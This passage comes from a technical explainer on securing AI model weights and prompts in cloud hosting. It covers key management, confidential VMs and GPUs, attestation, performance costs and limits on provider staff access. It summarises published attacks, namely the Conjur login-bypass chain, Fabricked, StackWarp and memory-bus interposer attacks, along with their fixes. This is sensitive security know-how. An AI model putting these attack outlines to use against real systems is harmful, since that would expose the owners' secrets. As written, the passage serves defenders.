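The KMS also logs each request to unwrap a data key. If 20 hosts start in a day and each unwraps one key, the log should show 20 requests, and a 21st needs an explanation. But one unwrapped key is enough to decrypt the whole terabyte, and the log doesn't show what the host does with the key afterwards.

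### Permissions that reach too far

The 1,212 separate keys in the example add little protection if one service account is allowed to decrypt with all of them. Engineers may set up such an account because it lets them add a customer or a model without changing permissions. There seems to be no well-documented public case of theft through overly broad decryption permissions. The Vertex AI account that could read every model in a project had a similar flaw, since its storage permissions were too broad.

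An attacker can also trick a service with broad permissions into using them for the wrong customer, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose a fine-tuning service is allowed to unwrap every customer's data keys. Tenant A submits a job but gives the location of tenant B's adapter. The KMS approves the request because it comes from an authorised service, so A receives a model built on B's adapter.

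To prevent this, the KMS has to check which customer the service is working for. The service can forward A's authorisation with the request, much as AWS's storage systems do. Or the owner can tie B's name to the wrapped data key, as GCM ties a position to a chunk. The KMS will then refuse to unwrap B's key, provided the service takes the name from A's login and never from the job A submitted.

A simpler failure is storing credentials next to the encrypted data. If a disk image contains both the encrypted weights and a long-lived password for the KMS, anyone who copies the image can decrypt the weights, provided the KMS accepts requests from outside the company's network. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, demonstrate how to run an encrypted AI model in the cloud. Their demonstration keeps administrator passwords in unencrypted files for convenience, but they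 warn against this for real systems and tell operators to delete the key service's file after setup. Short-lived credentials are safer still, because any left in an old disk image will have expired.

### Flaws in the software that stores secrets

Many companies run their own software for storing passwords, API keys and encryption keys. In 2025 Cyata, a security start-up, found 14 flaws in two widely used products, HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Cyata disclosed the flaws, collectively named Vault Fault, to the vendors in May, and that both vendors fixed them.

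The flaws in Conjur were the more serious for an exposed server, because together they let an attacker with no password take it over. Porat (2025), in *Exploiting a full chain of trust flaws*, describes the attack. It required only that Conjur accept logins from machines on AWS:

1. Conjur checks such a machine's identity by contacting an AWS server in the machine's region. It took the region's name from the login request without checking it properly, so an attacker could direct the check to their own server, which confirmed whatever identity the attacker claimed.
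2. Conjur also failed to check what kind of identity this was. The attacker could log in as a policy, the internal record that owns other accounts, instead of as a machine.
3. With the policy's rights, the attacker could create a new account and store code in it. Conjur then mistook the account for a template and ran the code.

The first step resembles the confused deputy problem, because Conjur relied on a response from a server the attacker chose when it granted access. CyberArk published identifiers for five flaws on 19 June, less than a month after Porat's first report.

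The nine flaws in Vault mostly concerned logins. In one, Vault counted failed logins separately for each spelling of a user name, while the company directory behind it ignored capital letters and extra spaces. Cyata calculated that an attacker could make about 10 billion guesses, instead of five, at one account's password before being locked out. Another flaw let administrators gain the unrestricted rights that Vault is supposed to withhold from them.

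The worst Vault flaw let an attacker run code on the server. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-6000*, the attacker must already be a privileged operator who can change the audit settings, and the server must have a folder for plug-ins. Because of these conditions, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6000* rates the flaw as important but not critical.

Cyata calls all 14 flaws high-severity, but only six of the scores on its page reach 7.0, where the "high" range begins. Cyata names no victims. HashiCorp (2025) published eight bulletins with fixed versions and a ninth for a low-risk flaw it had not yet fixed. In October it disclosed two more flaws, one of which let attackers bypass authentication, according to Cyber Security News' *HashiCorp Vault Vulnerabilities Let Attack Bypass Authentication And Trigger DoS Attack* (2025).

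Operators should patch this software as urgently as they patch a hypervisor and keep it off the public internet. They can also keep the wrapping keys for weights in an HSM. An attacker who takes over the software could then use those keys while in control of it but couldn't copy them to use later.

### Revoked keys and running hosts

Disabling a wrapping key stops new requests almost at once, but it doesn't affect data keys that hosts have already unwrapped. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of a customer who disables the key for an attached volume. The server keeps reading and writing the volume because the Nitro hardware still has the data key. Access fails only when the customer detaches the volume and tries to reattach it.

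A customer who suspects a theft should disable the key first, so that nobody can start another copy, and then stop the running hosts. If the thief might have the data key, the customer also has to re-encrypt the weights and delete the old copies. These steps don't recover weights that the thief has already decrypted. NIST recommends preparing a written recovery plan and an inventory of all keys. The customer needs the inventory to tell which files a stolen key can decrypt.

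The same delay gives the customer time to recover if someone disables a key by accident. The running hosts can keep working during the delay, so engineers should re-enable the key before they restart anything.

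## Confidential computing: keeping the host out of memory

Key management controls who may decrypt the weights, but on an ordinary host, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read them from memory once a guest has decrypted them. Confidential computing prevents this. The processor encrypts the guest's memory, checks access to each page, and signs a report of the software the guest started with. A model's owner can check the report before releasing a key.

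The two main confidential computing technologies for cloud servers are AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Both protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary programs run inside it without changes.

### Who owns each page

An AMD processor gives each confidential VM a random AES key when the VM starts. The memory controller uses that key to encrypt the guest's private pages when writing them to memory and decrypt them when reading them back. The hypervisor never gets the key. To exchange data with the hypervisor or most devices, the guest must mark pages as shared.

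With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still tamper with a guest's memory, because it controls the table that maps the guest's pages to the host's. It could swap two encrypted pages or replace a page with an older copy. SEV-SNP therefore adds a reverse map table, which records the owner of every 4,096-byte page of main memory and the guest address where it belongs. Each entry takes 16 bytes, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, so a host with 2 TB of memory needs a table of about 7.8 GB. Software can change the table only through special processor instructions.

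In the earlier example, guest A's page 12 was in host page 900. If A is a confidential VM, the hypervisor's options look like this:

| What the hypervisor tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read page 900 | It gets encrypted bytes |
| Write to page 900 | The processor finds that A owns the page and blocks the write |
| Map page 900 to A's page 13 | The entry lists page 12, so the processor blocks A's access |
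| Map page 900 into guest B | The entry lists A, so the processor blocks B's access |
| Take page 900 away and put a new page at A's page 12 | A has not accepted the new page, so A's next access raises an alarm inside A |

Intel uses a small signed program called the TDX module to protect guest memory. It runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter. The module manages the table that translates a protected guest's private addresses, and the hypervisor must call the module to add or remove pages. The guest must accept each new page, as on AMD. Intel's processors also prevent other software from reading the encrypted contents of private pages.

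Under both designs the hypervisor still decides when a guest runs and how much memory it gets.

### Extending the protection to a GPU

These features protect data in the processor and main memory, but a GPU is a separate device, connected to the processor over PCIe through hardware that the host controls. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires a processor with TDX or AMD's SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP because it also protects against tampering with memory.

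When an H100 starts in confidential mode, it sets aside most of its memory as a protected region that the host and other GPUs can't access. Programs running in the region can't write outside it. Only the GPU's copy engines can move ordinary data out, and they encrypt it first.

The driver inside the guest and the GPU agree on a secret and derive separate keys from it for each channel and direction. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, list 44 such keys on an H100. To send weights or a prompt to the GPU:

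1. The driver encrypts the data in the guest's private memory.
2. It places the encrypted copy in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the GPU can reach.
3. A copy engine fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

Results return by the same path in reverse. Each channel counts its messages and uses the count in the encryption, so an old message fails the check if the host resends it.

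Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tested how well the GPU blocks access by the host. They tried to read all 4,194,304 positions in the window through which a host normally controls an H100. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the positions returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, but NVIDIA doesn't document what some of these are for.

They also found leaks in the bounce buffers. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the queue information around them. A malicious host could therefore see when commands ran and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. Large transfers also took measurably longer than small ones. None of this exposed weights or prompts, but the researchers could not confirm how those are protected because the software that moves most of them is closed-source.

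### From Hopper to Blackwell

Large models need fast links between GPUs. Protected PCIe, Hopper's multi-GPU mode, encrypts traffic between the CPU and each GPU but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. An attacker who tapped the NVLink switches could read the data the GPUs exchange.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran eight B200 GPUs in one confidential VM with this encryption on. Each B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight hold 1,464 GB, enough for the 1 TB model in the earlier examples and some KV cache. With 80 GB GPUs, the model would span two servers. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, note that confidential GPU machines in the cloud could not use RDMA, and cite a limit of 3 GB per second between them, versus 40 GB per second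 between ordinary machines.

Blackwell was also supposed to work without bounce buffers. Under two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, a guest can check a GPU and then let it read private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. Gu and colleagues report that both GPU generations still used bounce buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and that Linux gained its first support for the new method in February 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected domain across a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell.

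NVIDIA blocks the host from accessing the H100's memory (HBM) but does not encrypt that memory, because attaching a probe inside the GPU's package is very hard. Asad and Grunseid describe data as encrypted in GPU memory, while Chrapek and colleagues correctly say the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and add that Blackwell fixes this.

On Blackwell GPUs, memory encryption depends on the product. NVIDIA's release notes specify encryption between the GPU and its memory for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package. This doesn't show that NVIDIA also encrypts the B200's HBM, which is inside the package. An owner should assume that the host can't access a B200's memory, but that anyone who can open the package and keep the chip working can read it. That risk is small compared with the others in this section.

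### Releasing the weight key

Encrypted memory helps only if the owner can tell that a machine really has it. A dishonest host could claim to run a confidential VM and start an ordinary one. The owner therefore keeps the data key on a key server outside the host's control and releases it after attestation:

1. The host starts the confidential VM. The processor hashes the guest's first code, and measured boot then hashes each later stage. The last stage can include the root hash of a read-only disk, which covers the serving engine.
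2. The guest asks the key server for the weight key. The server replies with a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
3. The guest creates a public and a private key. It hashes the public key together with the challenge and asks the processor for a signed report that includes the result.
4. The guest obtains a signed report from the GPU, also in answer to the challenge.
5. The key server checks both reports.
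6. If they pass, the server encrypts the weight key with the guest's public key and sends it. Only the guest has the private key, so the host can't use what it carries.

The server's checks each exclude a different trick.

| Check | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Signatures lead back to AMD or Intel, and to NVIDIA | Software that imitates the hardware |
| The makers have not revoked the certificates | Chips whose keys are known to have leaked |
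| The challenge matches | A report saved from an earlier session |
| Firmware and microcode versions are recent enough | Flaws that the makers have fixed |
| The hashes match approved values | Altered guest software or GPU firmware |
| Debugging is off on the processor and the GPU | A genuine machine whose protections the host can bypass |
| The processor's report covers the public key | Another machine that collects the reply |

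AMD's chips derive their signing key from a secret in the chip and the versions of the installed firmware, so a chip running old firmware can't sign as if it were running the new version. An H100's report contains up to 64 measurements, which the verifier compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware release.

The reports describe how the machine started. If an attacker breaks into the guest an hour later, its startup hashes will still be correct.

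### Two genuine reports from the wrong pair of chips

A key server can verify both the processor report and the GPU report and still release the key to an unsafe machine. Suppose a dishonest operator runs a confidential VM on a machine whose GPU, Y, is in ordinary mode. The operator also owns GPU X, in another building, which is in confidential mode. The operator forwards the key server's challenge to the VM and to GPU X. Both return valid reports, so the key server releases the key. If the VM relies on the key server to check the GPU, it then loads the weights into GPU Y, where the host can read them.

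The challenge proves that the processor's and GPU's reports are both new, but not that the two chips are connected. To prove the connection, the guest's software must check the GPU over the same encrypted session that will carry the model weights, and stop if the check fails. The key server can confirm from the processor's report that the guest runs this software. The guest can also include a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's report, so that nobody can substitute another GPU's report in transit.

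All of this depends on the processor's report. An attacker who can forge one can claim that the right software checked the right GPU.

### How the clouds differ

The large clouds offer several versions of this design, which differ mainly in how much of the checking the provider does itself.

| Design | What keeps the host out | Who vouches for the machine | Confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS's hypervisor and Nitro hardware | AWS | None |
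| AWS machines with SEV-SNP | The AMD processor | AMD's chip | None |
| Azure | SEV-SNP or TDX, with a Microsoft layer inside the guest | The chip, through Microsoft's attestation service or another | H100, with AMD processors |
| Google Cloud | SEV-SNP or TDX | The chip, through Google's attestation service or another | One H100 per machine, with TDX |
| NIST's demonstration | TDX on Azure | The chip, through Intel's attestation service | None |

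An AWS enclave is a small virtual machine, without its own disk or network connection, that AWS's hypervisor isolates from the customer's main one. Amazon's KMS can release a key only to an enclave whose software has the right hashes. In 2025 AWS extended attestation to ordinary virtual machines, including ones with GPUs. These measures protect customers against their own engineers and altered software, but not against AWS, which makes the hypervisor and signs the attestation report.

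Microsoft's paravisor, a software layer inside the guest, lets customers use operating systems with almost no support for SEV-SNP. It has more control over the guest's memory than the operating system does, so customers have to trust it too. If Microsoft also runs the attestation service and the key vault, the setup gives customers little protection from Microsoft itself. Customers who want that protection should run the key server elsewhere and check the chip makers' signatures directly.

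A draft NIST report by Bartock and colleagues, published in May 2026, shows how to separate checking attestation from releasing keys. An Intel service checks the TDX attestation report, and a separate key broker applies the owner's policy before it wraps the key for the guest. The demonstration, which decrypts a small model that predicts diabetes risk, doesn't use a GPU, so it doesn't cover how to link the CPU's and GPU's attestation reports.

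Its sample policy also contains a mistake. The text describes a policy that releases the key only to a machine with up-to-date firmware, but the sample sets that requirement to "false". An operator who copied the sample unchanged would send keys to machines with known flaws.

### What it costs

Published estimates of the slowdown range from under 1% to almost 40%. The differences come mostly from the software and the kind of work.

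| Study | Hardware | Model and load | Compared with | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, TDX, Google Cloud | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | The same machine type, mode off | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | The same | 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 NVL, AMD processor, Azure | Llama 2 7B, various batch and prompt sizes | Azure's ordinary version | 4.4–7.5% |
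| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, TDX, no GPU | Llama 2 7B, batch of 6, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | The bare machine | 5.5–10.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), mostly writing replies | The same server, mode off | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, TDX | The same | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, TDX, untuned software | Qwen3-8B | The same | 35–39% |
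| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, TDX | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | The same | 10–13% |

The first two rows come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The paper reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the slower, confidential result, so its figures show how much extra hardware an operator would need to handle the same load. As a share of the ordinary machine's result, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

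Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. This is probably a poor measure of the delay caused by confidential mode itself. In a second test, the ordinary machine completed at most 1.54 Mistral requests per second, so requests arriving at 10 per second must have been queueing. With a backlog that long, a modest loss of throughput is enough to lengthen the wait by about 20%.

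Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that benefits from low overhead figures. Their measurements are still the best controlled of the three, because they ran every comparison on one server and changed only the confidential mode. NVIDIA also reports minimal overhead for confidential inference on Blackwell, in a test of Qwen 3.5.

For small jobs, a confidential VM can be cheaper without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues calculated that, with few simultaneous requests, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a processor with TDX. The processor's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was too large for one processor's share of memory and missed their target of 200 milliseconds per token.

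### Where the time goes

A GPU calculates at full speed in confidential mode because it works on decrypted numbers in its own memory. The delays come from communication.

Each time the processor tells the GPU to run a small program, it has to send an encrypted command. On a B200, this raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid's test used about 181 commands per token, so the extra 12.25 microseconds per command adds about 2,200 microseconds per token. The measured time per token rose by more than that, from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds, so the slower commands account for about 60% of the increase. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 extra microseconds per command as a minimum.

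Most of this delay is avoidable. CUDA graphs let the processor record a sequence of commands once and start it with a single command. With graphs, the same step took 2,500 microseconds in ordinary mode and 2,589 in confidential mode, a difference of 4%. Serving engines also need changes so that they don't wait each time they copy a finished token back from the GPU. With graphs and these changes, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%.

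Large copies run at about 10 GB per second per GPU, because one processor core encrypts the data for each GPU. At that rate, loading 1 TB into eight B200s in parallel would take about 12.5 seconds, much less than the minutes it can take to fetch and decrypt the file.

NVLink encryption is harder to avoid. GPUs exchange the most data when they process a long prompt together or train a model, so training loses 10% to 13% of its performance. An operator can reduce the loss by using no more GPUs than the model needs. In Asad and Grunseid's test, four B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, with about half the overhead from confidential computing.

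These costs seem acceptable for most valuable models. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a 3% loss on an eight-GPU server costs about $4,200 a year, and a 15% loss about $21,000.

### Attacks that need only software

Two attacks from 2026 broke SEV-SNP without touching the hardware.

Fabricked, from researchers at ETH Zurich, attacks the host as it starts. Inside an AMD processor, a network called the Infinity Fabric routes memory requests. The motherboard's firmware, which the cloud operator controls, sets up some of these routes, even though SEV-SNP is supposed to work without trusting that firmware. Malicious firmware can redirect the writes that the security processor makes to prepare the page-ownership table. The security processor reports success, but the table still contains whatever the attacker left there.

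With the table unset, the hypervisor can change records that should be protected from it. It can switch on debugging for a guest, which makes the security processor decrypt the guest's memory on request, and it can replace the startup hash in the guest's report. The attack doesn't depend on lucky timing. It affects the third to fifth generations of AMD's EPYC server processors, and AMD has released firmware that prevents it.

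The StackWarp attack, from the CISPA research centre in Germany, changes the guest's behaviour without reading its memory. Programs keep return addresses and temporary values on a stack, and the processor tracks the top of the stack with a pointer. AMD's processors have a circuit that speeds up this tracking. A malicious host can time when it switches the circuit off and on from the other thread of the same core, and so move the guest's pointer by an amount the attacker chooses. The guest then reads the wrong value or continues running from the wrong place in the program.

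The researchers used this flaw to recover an RSA private key from one faulty signature, log in without a password and gain root access inside the guest. The attack requires administrator rights on the host and a core with both threads in use. AMD rated the flaw below high severity and began releasing microcode fixes in July 2025, before publication. Turning off the second thread also blocks the attack.

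A key server can enforce these defences by refusing any machine whose attestation report shows that it lacks them. AMD's reports include the firmware and microcode versions and whether a second thread per core is enabled. Old firmware can't sign reports as new firmware, so an unpatched host can't use Fabricked to pass as a patched one. The sample policy in NIST's draft accepts outdated firmware, which would remove the equivalent protection on Intel machines.

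### Attacks on the memory bus

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. In each case the attacker also controlled the host's software.

| Attack | Products | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs Intel reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Decrypted SGX memory; false SEV-SNP reports |
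| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs Intel reports; private keys from an AMD guest |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects individual programs instead of virtual machines. Intel's servers still use an SGX program to sign TDX reports.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in memory encryption. To save time and space, the processors they attack always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. Someone who records the memory traffic can't decrypt it but can recognise repeated values. A program uses a new secret number for each signature it makes. The researchers identified parts of this number by comparing encrypted values, then calculated the private signing key.

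Battering RAM is an active attack that uses a board placed between the processor and its memory. The board behaves normally while the computer checks its memory at startup. A switch then makes two addresses point to the same location, so the attacker can save encrypted data and put it back later. All SGX programs on a machine share one memory key, so the attacker can have another SGX program decrypt the victim's data. Each AMD guest has its own key, which prevents this, but the attacker can still make an altered guest look like an approved one by restoring an old startup hash.

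Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind are outside the stated scope of their products' protections, and a software update can't fix the underlying weakness. The GPU's HBM is much harder to tap this way, but that helps little because the driver in the guest holds the keys for the GPU's encrypted channels, and an attacker who gets into the guest can use them.

Locked data centres protect the memory of guests running there from attacks that need physical access, but they don't protect attestation. An attacker can buy an Intel server, extract its signing key at home and use the key to sign a false report for an ordinary virtual machine. TEE.fail showed that such an attacker can also borrow a report from a real GPU elsewhere, as in the example of GPUs X and Y. The owner's key server would then release the weight key to an attacker who had never entered a cloud data centre.

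The owner can prevent this by accepting only processors in the provider's buildings. Reports can identify the chip, so the provider can give the owner a list of these processors, and the key server can reject all others. The owner must then trust the provider to keep the list accurate and its buildings locked. That is reasonable for weights valuable enough to justify the cost of such an attack, because the provider's ordinary staff and a remote attacker on the host still can't read the memory.

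### What the hardware leaves open

Even on perfect hardware, confidential computing doesn't protect a guest from bugs in its own software. If a bug in the serving engine lets an attacker run code through a request, that code runs inside the protected memory and can read everything the engine can. Attestation proves which version of the engine started, so the key server can withhold keys from versions with known flaws, but someone has to keep the server's list of approved hashes current. The guest can also leak secrets without an attack, for example by writing prompts to an unencrypted log.

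The host can still observe when the guest uses the network, how much data moves to the GPU and which memory pages the guest requests. Gu and colleagues cite attacks on both SEV-SNP and TDX that extracted information about a guest's secrets from the processor's performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions. NVIDIA turns off the GPU's own counters in confidential mode. Carefully written cryptographic software avoids patterns that depend on a key, but a language model takes longer to produce a longer reply, and hiding that difference would require padding every reply.

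The hardware also does not keep the service running. The host can stop a confidential VM, deny it processor time or refuse to start it, and both the processor and GPU designs exclude this from their guarantees. A model owner who fears a hostile provider needs a second provider with its own copy of the encrypted weights.

A company that serves a model through a shared endpoint may run it in confidential VMs to protect the weights from its cloud provider. Its customers can't tell whether their prompts go to such a machine, or what software reads them there, unless the company passes the attestation reports on to them. The reports are also of little use unless outsiders can match the hashes in them to code that someone has examined, which Apple tries to make possible with its Private Cloud Compute.

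## Limiting what the provider's operators can do

Operations privilege is the access that a provider's staff and automated tools have to hosts, storage and the control plane. Providers need this access to repair and patch hosts. Confidential computing makes much of it harmless, but on an ordinary host the model's owner depends on the provider to limit what its operators can do.

### Eight operations that expose a host

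| Operation | Why operators need it | What it can give a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to the host | Repairing faults by hand | Every ordinary guest's memory, with administrator rights |
| Attaching a debugger | Finding out why a program hangs | The program's memory, including weights and prompts |
| Taking a snapshot | Backups and recovery | A copy of a disk, and sometimes of memory |
| Mounting a volume | Repairing a guest that won't start | Every file on the volume |
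| Changing a route | Moving traffic around a fault | Traffic, most of it encrypted |
| Updating firmware | Fixing flaws in devices | Code that survives a new operating system |
| Granting a key permission | Letting a new service read its data | Whatever the key protects |
| Deploying host software | Installing patches | All of the above, on every host that receives it |

An attacker who steals an operator's login can do whatever that operator could do, and the logs will show the operator's name. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that ransomware gangs routinely try to steal administrators' credentials. Honest operators also leak data by accident, as in Apple's example of an administrator who copies users' data while rushing to back up a failing server.

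Automated tools often have more access than any one person. An attacker who controls the deployment service can install software that performs the other seven operations. In the Virtualizor hijack, attackers gained root access to hosts in a similar way, through an update.

A customer might not see such an attack in the provider's records. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the logs that Google gives customers omit access by its standard automated systems. Google has several people review the code those systems run instead. Omitting this access keeps the logs readable, but if an attacker got malicious code through the review, the customer's log would not show that code's access.

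### One support request from start to finish

Suppose a host has eight passthrough GPUs, all rented by one customer, and GPU 5 stops responding. The following procedure combines the stricter parts of several providers' practices:

1. At 14:00 the provider's monitoring records the fault, and the customer opens a support ticket.
2. At 14:10 an engineer requests one hour of diagnostic access to that host and cites the ticket.
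3. The access system checks that the ticket is open, that monitoring shows a fault on the same host, and that the engineer is on duty and has logged in with a second factor.
4. **Two people must agree:** a colleague from another team reads the request and approves it.
5. **Two organisations must agree:** the customer's approver accepts the request at 14:30.
6. The access system issues a credential that works only on this host and only until 15:30.
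7. The engineer chooses from a fixed set of commands. The GPU's driver runs in the customer's guest, so these commands read only connection errors, temperatures, power use and the server's hardware log. None of them opens a shell or reads memory.
8. A filter lets numbers and known error codes through and removes any other text.
9. At 15:30 the credential expires, whether or not the engineer has finished. The customer receives a list of the commands, and the provider keeps a copy where the engineer can't edit it.

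If the engineer handles 200 such requests a year, someone who steals the engineer's login can use it for at most 200 host-hours in that year, compared with 8.76 million if the engineer had permanent access to 1,000 hosts. But the fixed command set matters more than the time limit, because an hour on the right host gives a thief with a shell plenty of time to copy out a large model.

The filter has to control the kind of output as well as the amount, because even 1 MB could hold 31,250 wrapping keys, or about 80 prompts of 12 kB each.

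Amazon gives its staff fixed commands for the control plane of its managed Kubernetes service. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation* says that staff can run only approved diagnostic actions and that several people must approve any change to the tools. Customers can turn on logs of what staff do through the cluster's interface. NCC Group, a British security consultancy, reviewed the architecture and found no gaps that would directly compromise these claims. But customers are usually still responsible for securing the worker nodes, where a model would run.

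### Collusion, false tickets and escorts

Two engineers who collude can pass step 4, but they still need the customer's approval. An attacker who has stolen the customer administrator's login can open a false ticket and then approve the resulting request. The check against monitoring data blocks this while the host is healthy, but not if the attacker can cause a real fault, for example by crashing a GPU, as GPUThor demonstrated.

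Even then, a corrupt engineer gets only the filtered diagnostics. It is far more dangerous if the person who writes a new command and the person who reviews it collude, because they could add one that reads memory on every host. **A change to the command set therefore needs stricter approval than access to one machine.**

Reviewers also need time to examine each request. If each host needs one session a year, a provider with 1,000 hosts handles about three requests a day. A provider with 100,000 hosts handles about 274, and its reviewers are likely to start approving requests out of habit. Automating routine diagnostics would reduce the number of requests, so reviewers could examine the rest properly.

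A second person who supervises an operator must also understand the work. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping Microsoft maintain US Defense Department cloud systems under the supervision of "digital escorts". The escorts were US workers with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands. Many lacked the skills to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said the engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data, and that it also reviewed requests internally.

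The arrangement covered sensitive but unclassified military data. ProPublica described how someone could have taken or damaged that data but did not report a theft, and the case did not involve model weights. Within days, Microsoft said that teams in China would no longer support the department's cloud systems. A fixed set of commands would have made the escorts more useful, because specialists could have reviewed each command in advance.

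### Logs, approvals and hosts without a login

Providers can record access after it happens, ask the customer first, or build hosts that offer no interactive access.

| System | Control | Main exceptions | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Access Transparency | Logs staff access for the customer | Legal bans on notice; automated systems; queries that don't target customer data | The entries Google provides, but not whether any are missing |
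| Azure Customer Lockbox | Customer approves first | Emergencies; accidental exposure; legal demands; unsupported services | Requests and decisions in the customer's logs |
| Google Access Approval | Customer approves first | The same as for Access Transparency; automatic approval in urgent outages | Signed approvals and a history of requests |
| AWS Nitro | No login to the host | AWS can still install new signed software | Published design reviews; attestation signed by AWS |
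| Apple Private Cloud Compute | No remote shell or debugger | Apple can still release new signed software | Published software and the log that users' devices check |

After-the-fact logs can reveal a theft, though not prevent it, and may deter staff who expect to be caught. Customers have to compare the entries with their own support tickets. If Google attributes an access to a support case nobody opened, the customer has good reason to investigate.

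With Customer Lockbox, Microsoft asks the customer for approval when an engineer needs direct access to the customer's data. Approval lasts for a stated period, and an unanswered request expires after four days. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, an eight-GPU server left idle for those four days costs $1,536. If the delay stops a 512-GPU training job, the idle time costs about $98,000, so the customer needs someone available to approve requests at night.

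Microsoft staff can bypass Lockbox in emergencies. Microsoft says these are rare and that most don't require access to customer data, and it cites SOC 2 audits, in which outside accountants examine a company's controls. Staff may also see customer data by accident, for example while recording packets to diagnose a network fault. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, still listed these exceptions in April 2026 and added that an administrator has to enable Lockbox for the whole organisation.

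Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes a similar system, in which a customer can also revoke an active approval. Google may approve its own request during an urgent outage, but it records that it did. A customer can prevent these self-approvals by requiring approvals to be signed with a key the customer manages and by using another service that gives the reason for each use of an encryption key. For valuable weights, preventing self-approval seems worth the risk of a longer outage.

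Approval systems cover only people who use the provider's official tools. They don't stop a tenant who escapes from a virtual machine, and a government can seek data from the provider without going through the customer. In a white paper, Google Cloud lists legal requests among the reasons its staff may access customer data, along with customer support, outages or tool failures, and reviews that Google starts itself.

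### What NCC Group checked at Amazon

AWS says no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read a guest's memory or read data on encrypted volumes. Staff maintain the hosts through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can reach customer data. When a rare fault needs closer study, AWS has to reproduce it with the customer on separate debugging hardware. This takes longer than debugging the live machine, but it means an attacker who steals an operator's login can't use it to open a shell on the host.

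NCC Group reviewed the design at AWS's request in late 2022, and Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, published the results the following May. As Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, recounts, the review examined seven claims:

- Employees can't log in to the underlying host.
- Administrative commands can't reach customer content on the host.
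- Employees can't read local storage or encrypted network volumes.
- Employees can't read encrypted network traffic.
- Every administrative command requires a login and permission.
- AWS logs every use of those commands.
- Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service.

NCC found no gaps "as a matter of design", which is useful evidence about the architecture but doesn't show that every host has matched the design since 2022. The storage claim doesn't cover unencrypted network volumes. Given the last claim, the main remaining danger is a malicious change that passes AWS's review and receives a valid signature.

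In 2026 AWS added mathematical proofs for part of the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to guests' memory, processor state and devices. The proofs cover the calls that start, run and stop a virtual machine, and they assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. If those assumptions hold, the proofs rule out classes of mistakes that a design review could miss. The component runs only on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processors, so it doesn't yet protect GPU hosts built around Intel or AMD processors. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

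AWS applies the same approach to Bedrock, its service for using models through shared endpoints. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says all Bedrock models run on an engine called Mantle. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, also from AWS, says the engine has no remote shells or serial consoles, and the services that handle weights and prompts also use attestation. AWS cites no independent review of Mantle there, so customers have less outside evidence for it than for Nitro.

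### How Apple lets outsiders check its software

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Log entries and measurements can leave a server only if Apple defined them in advance. Each restart destroys the keys to the server's data volume, so a thief who removes the drive later can't read old requests.

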